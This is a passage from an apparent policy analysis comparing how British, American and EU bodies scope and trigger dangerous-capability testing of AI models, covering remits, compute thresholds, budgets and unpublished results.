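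Secrecy is a plausible reason for public institutes to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, but it does not explain why the British and American remits differ, since both countries have extensive intelligence services. In late 2024, before CAISI received its new instructions, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 on biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, the last of which is an enabling capability. It seems unlikely that the US then lost the knowledge or skill to test it, so a change in political priorities better explains the narrower wording of 2025. Neither government has said this, and CAISI may still test such abilities without publishing the results.

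The EU probably uses a general trigger because its rules must be enforceable. Companies need to know whether a law covers them, preferably before they finish a model. They can estimate training compute in advance, but they cannot know the result of a scenario test on a model that does not exist yet. The preamble supports part of this explanation, since it describes compute as an approximation of capability. AISI does not need a legal threshold because it can choose which models to examine.

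NIST's draft gives cost as a reason for the order of its tests, but cost is not a stated reason for the differences between countries. A smaller budget could push an institute towards question sets and away from long trials with people. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's rewritten news report, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year and says its British counterpart receives substantially more. One laboratory study that cost as much as the trial by Hong and colleagues would use about a fifth of the US budget. The US centre has also had several changes of leadership, so money is probably not its only constraint.

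These comparisons rely on what governments choose to publish. AISI says it cannot disclose its full methods and research objectives, and its agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science. Governments have the most reason to withhold scenario tests that use secret information about attackers, so the public record may understate how much of this testing they do.
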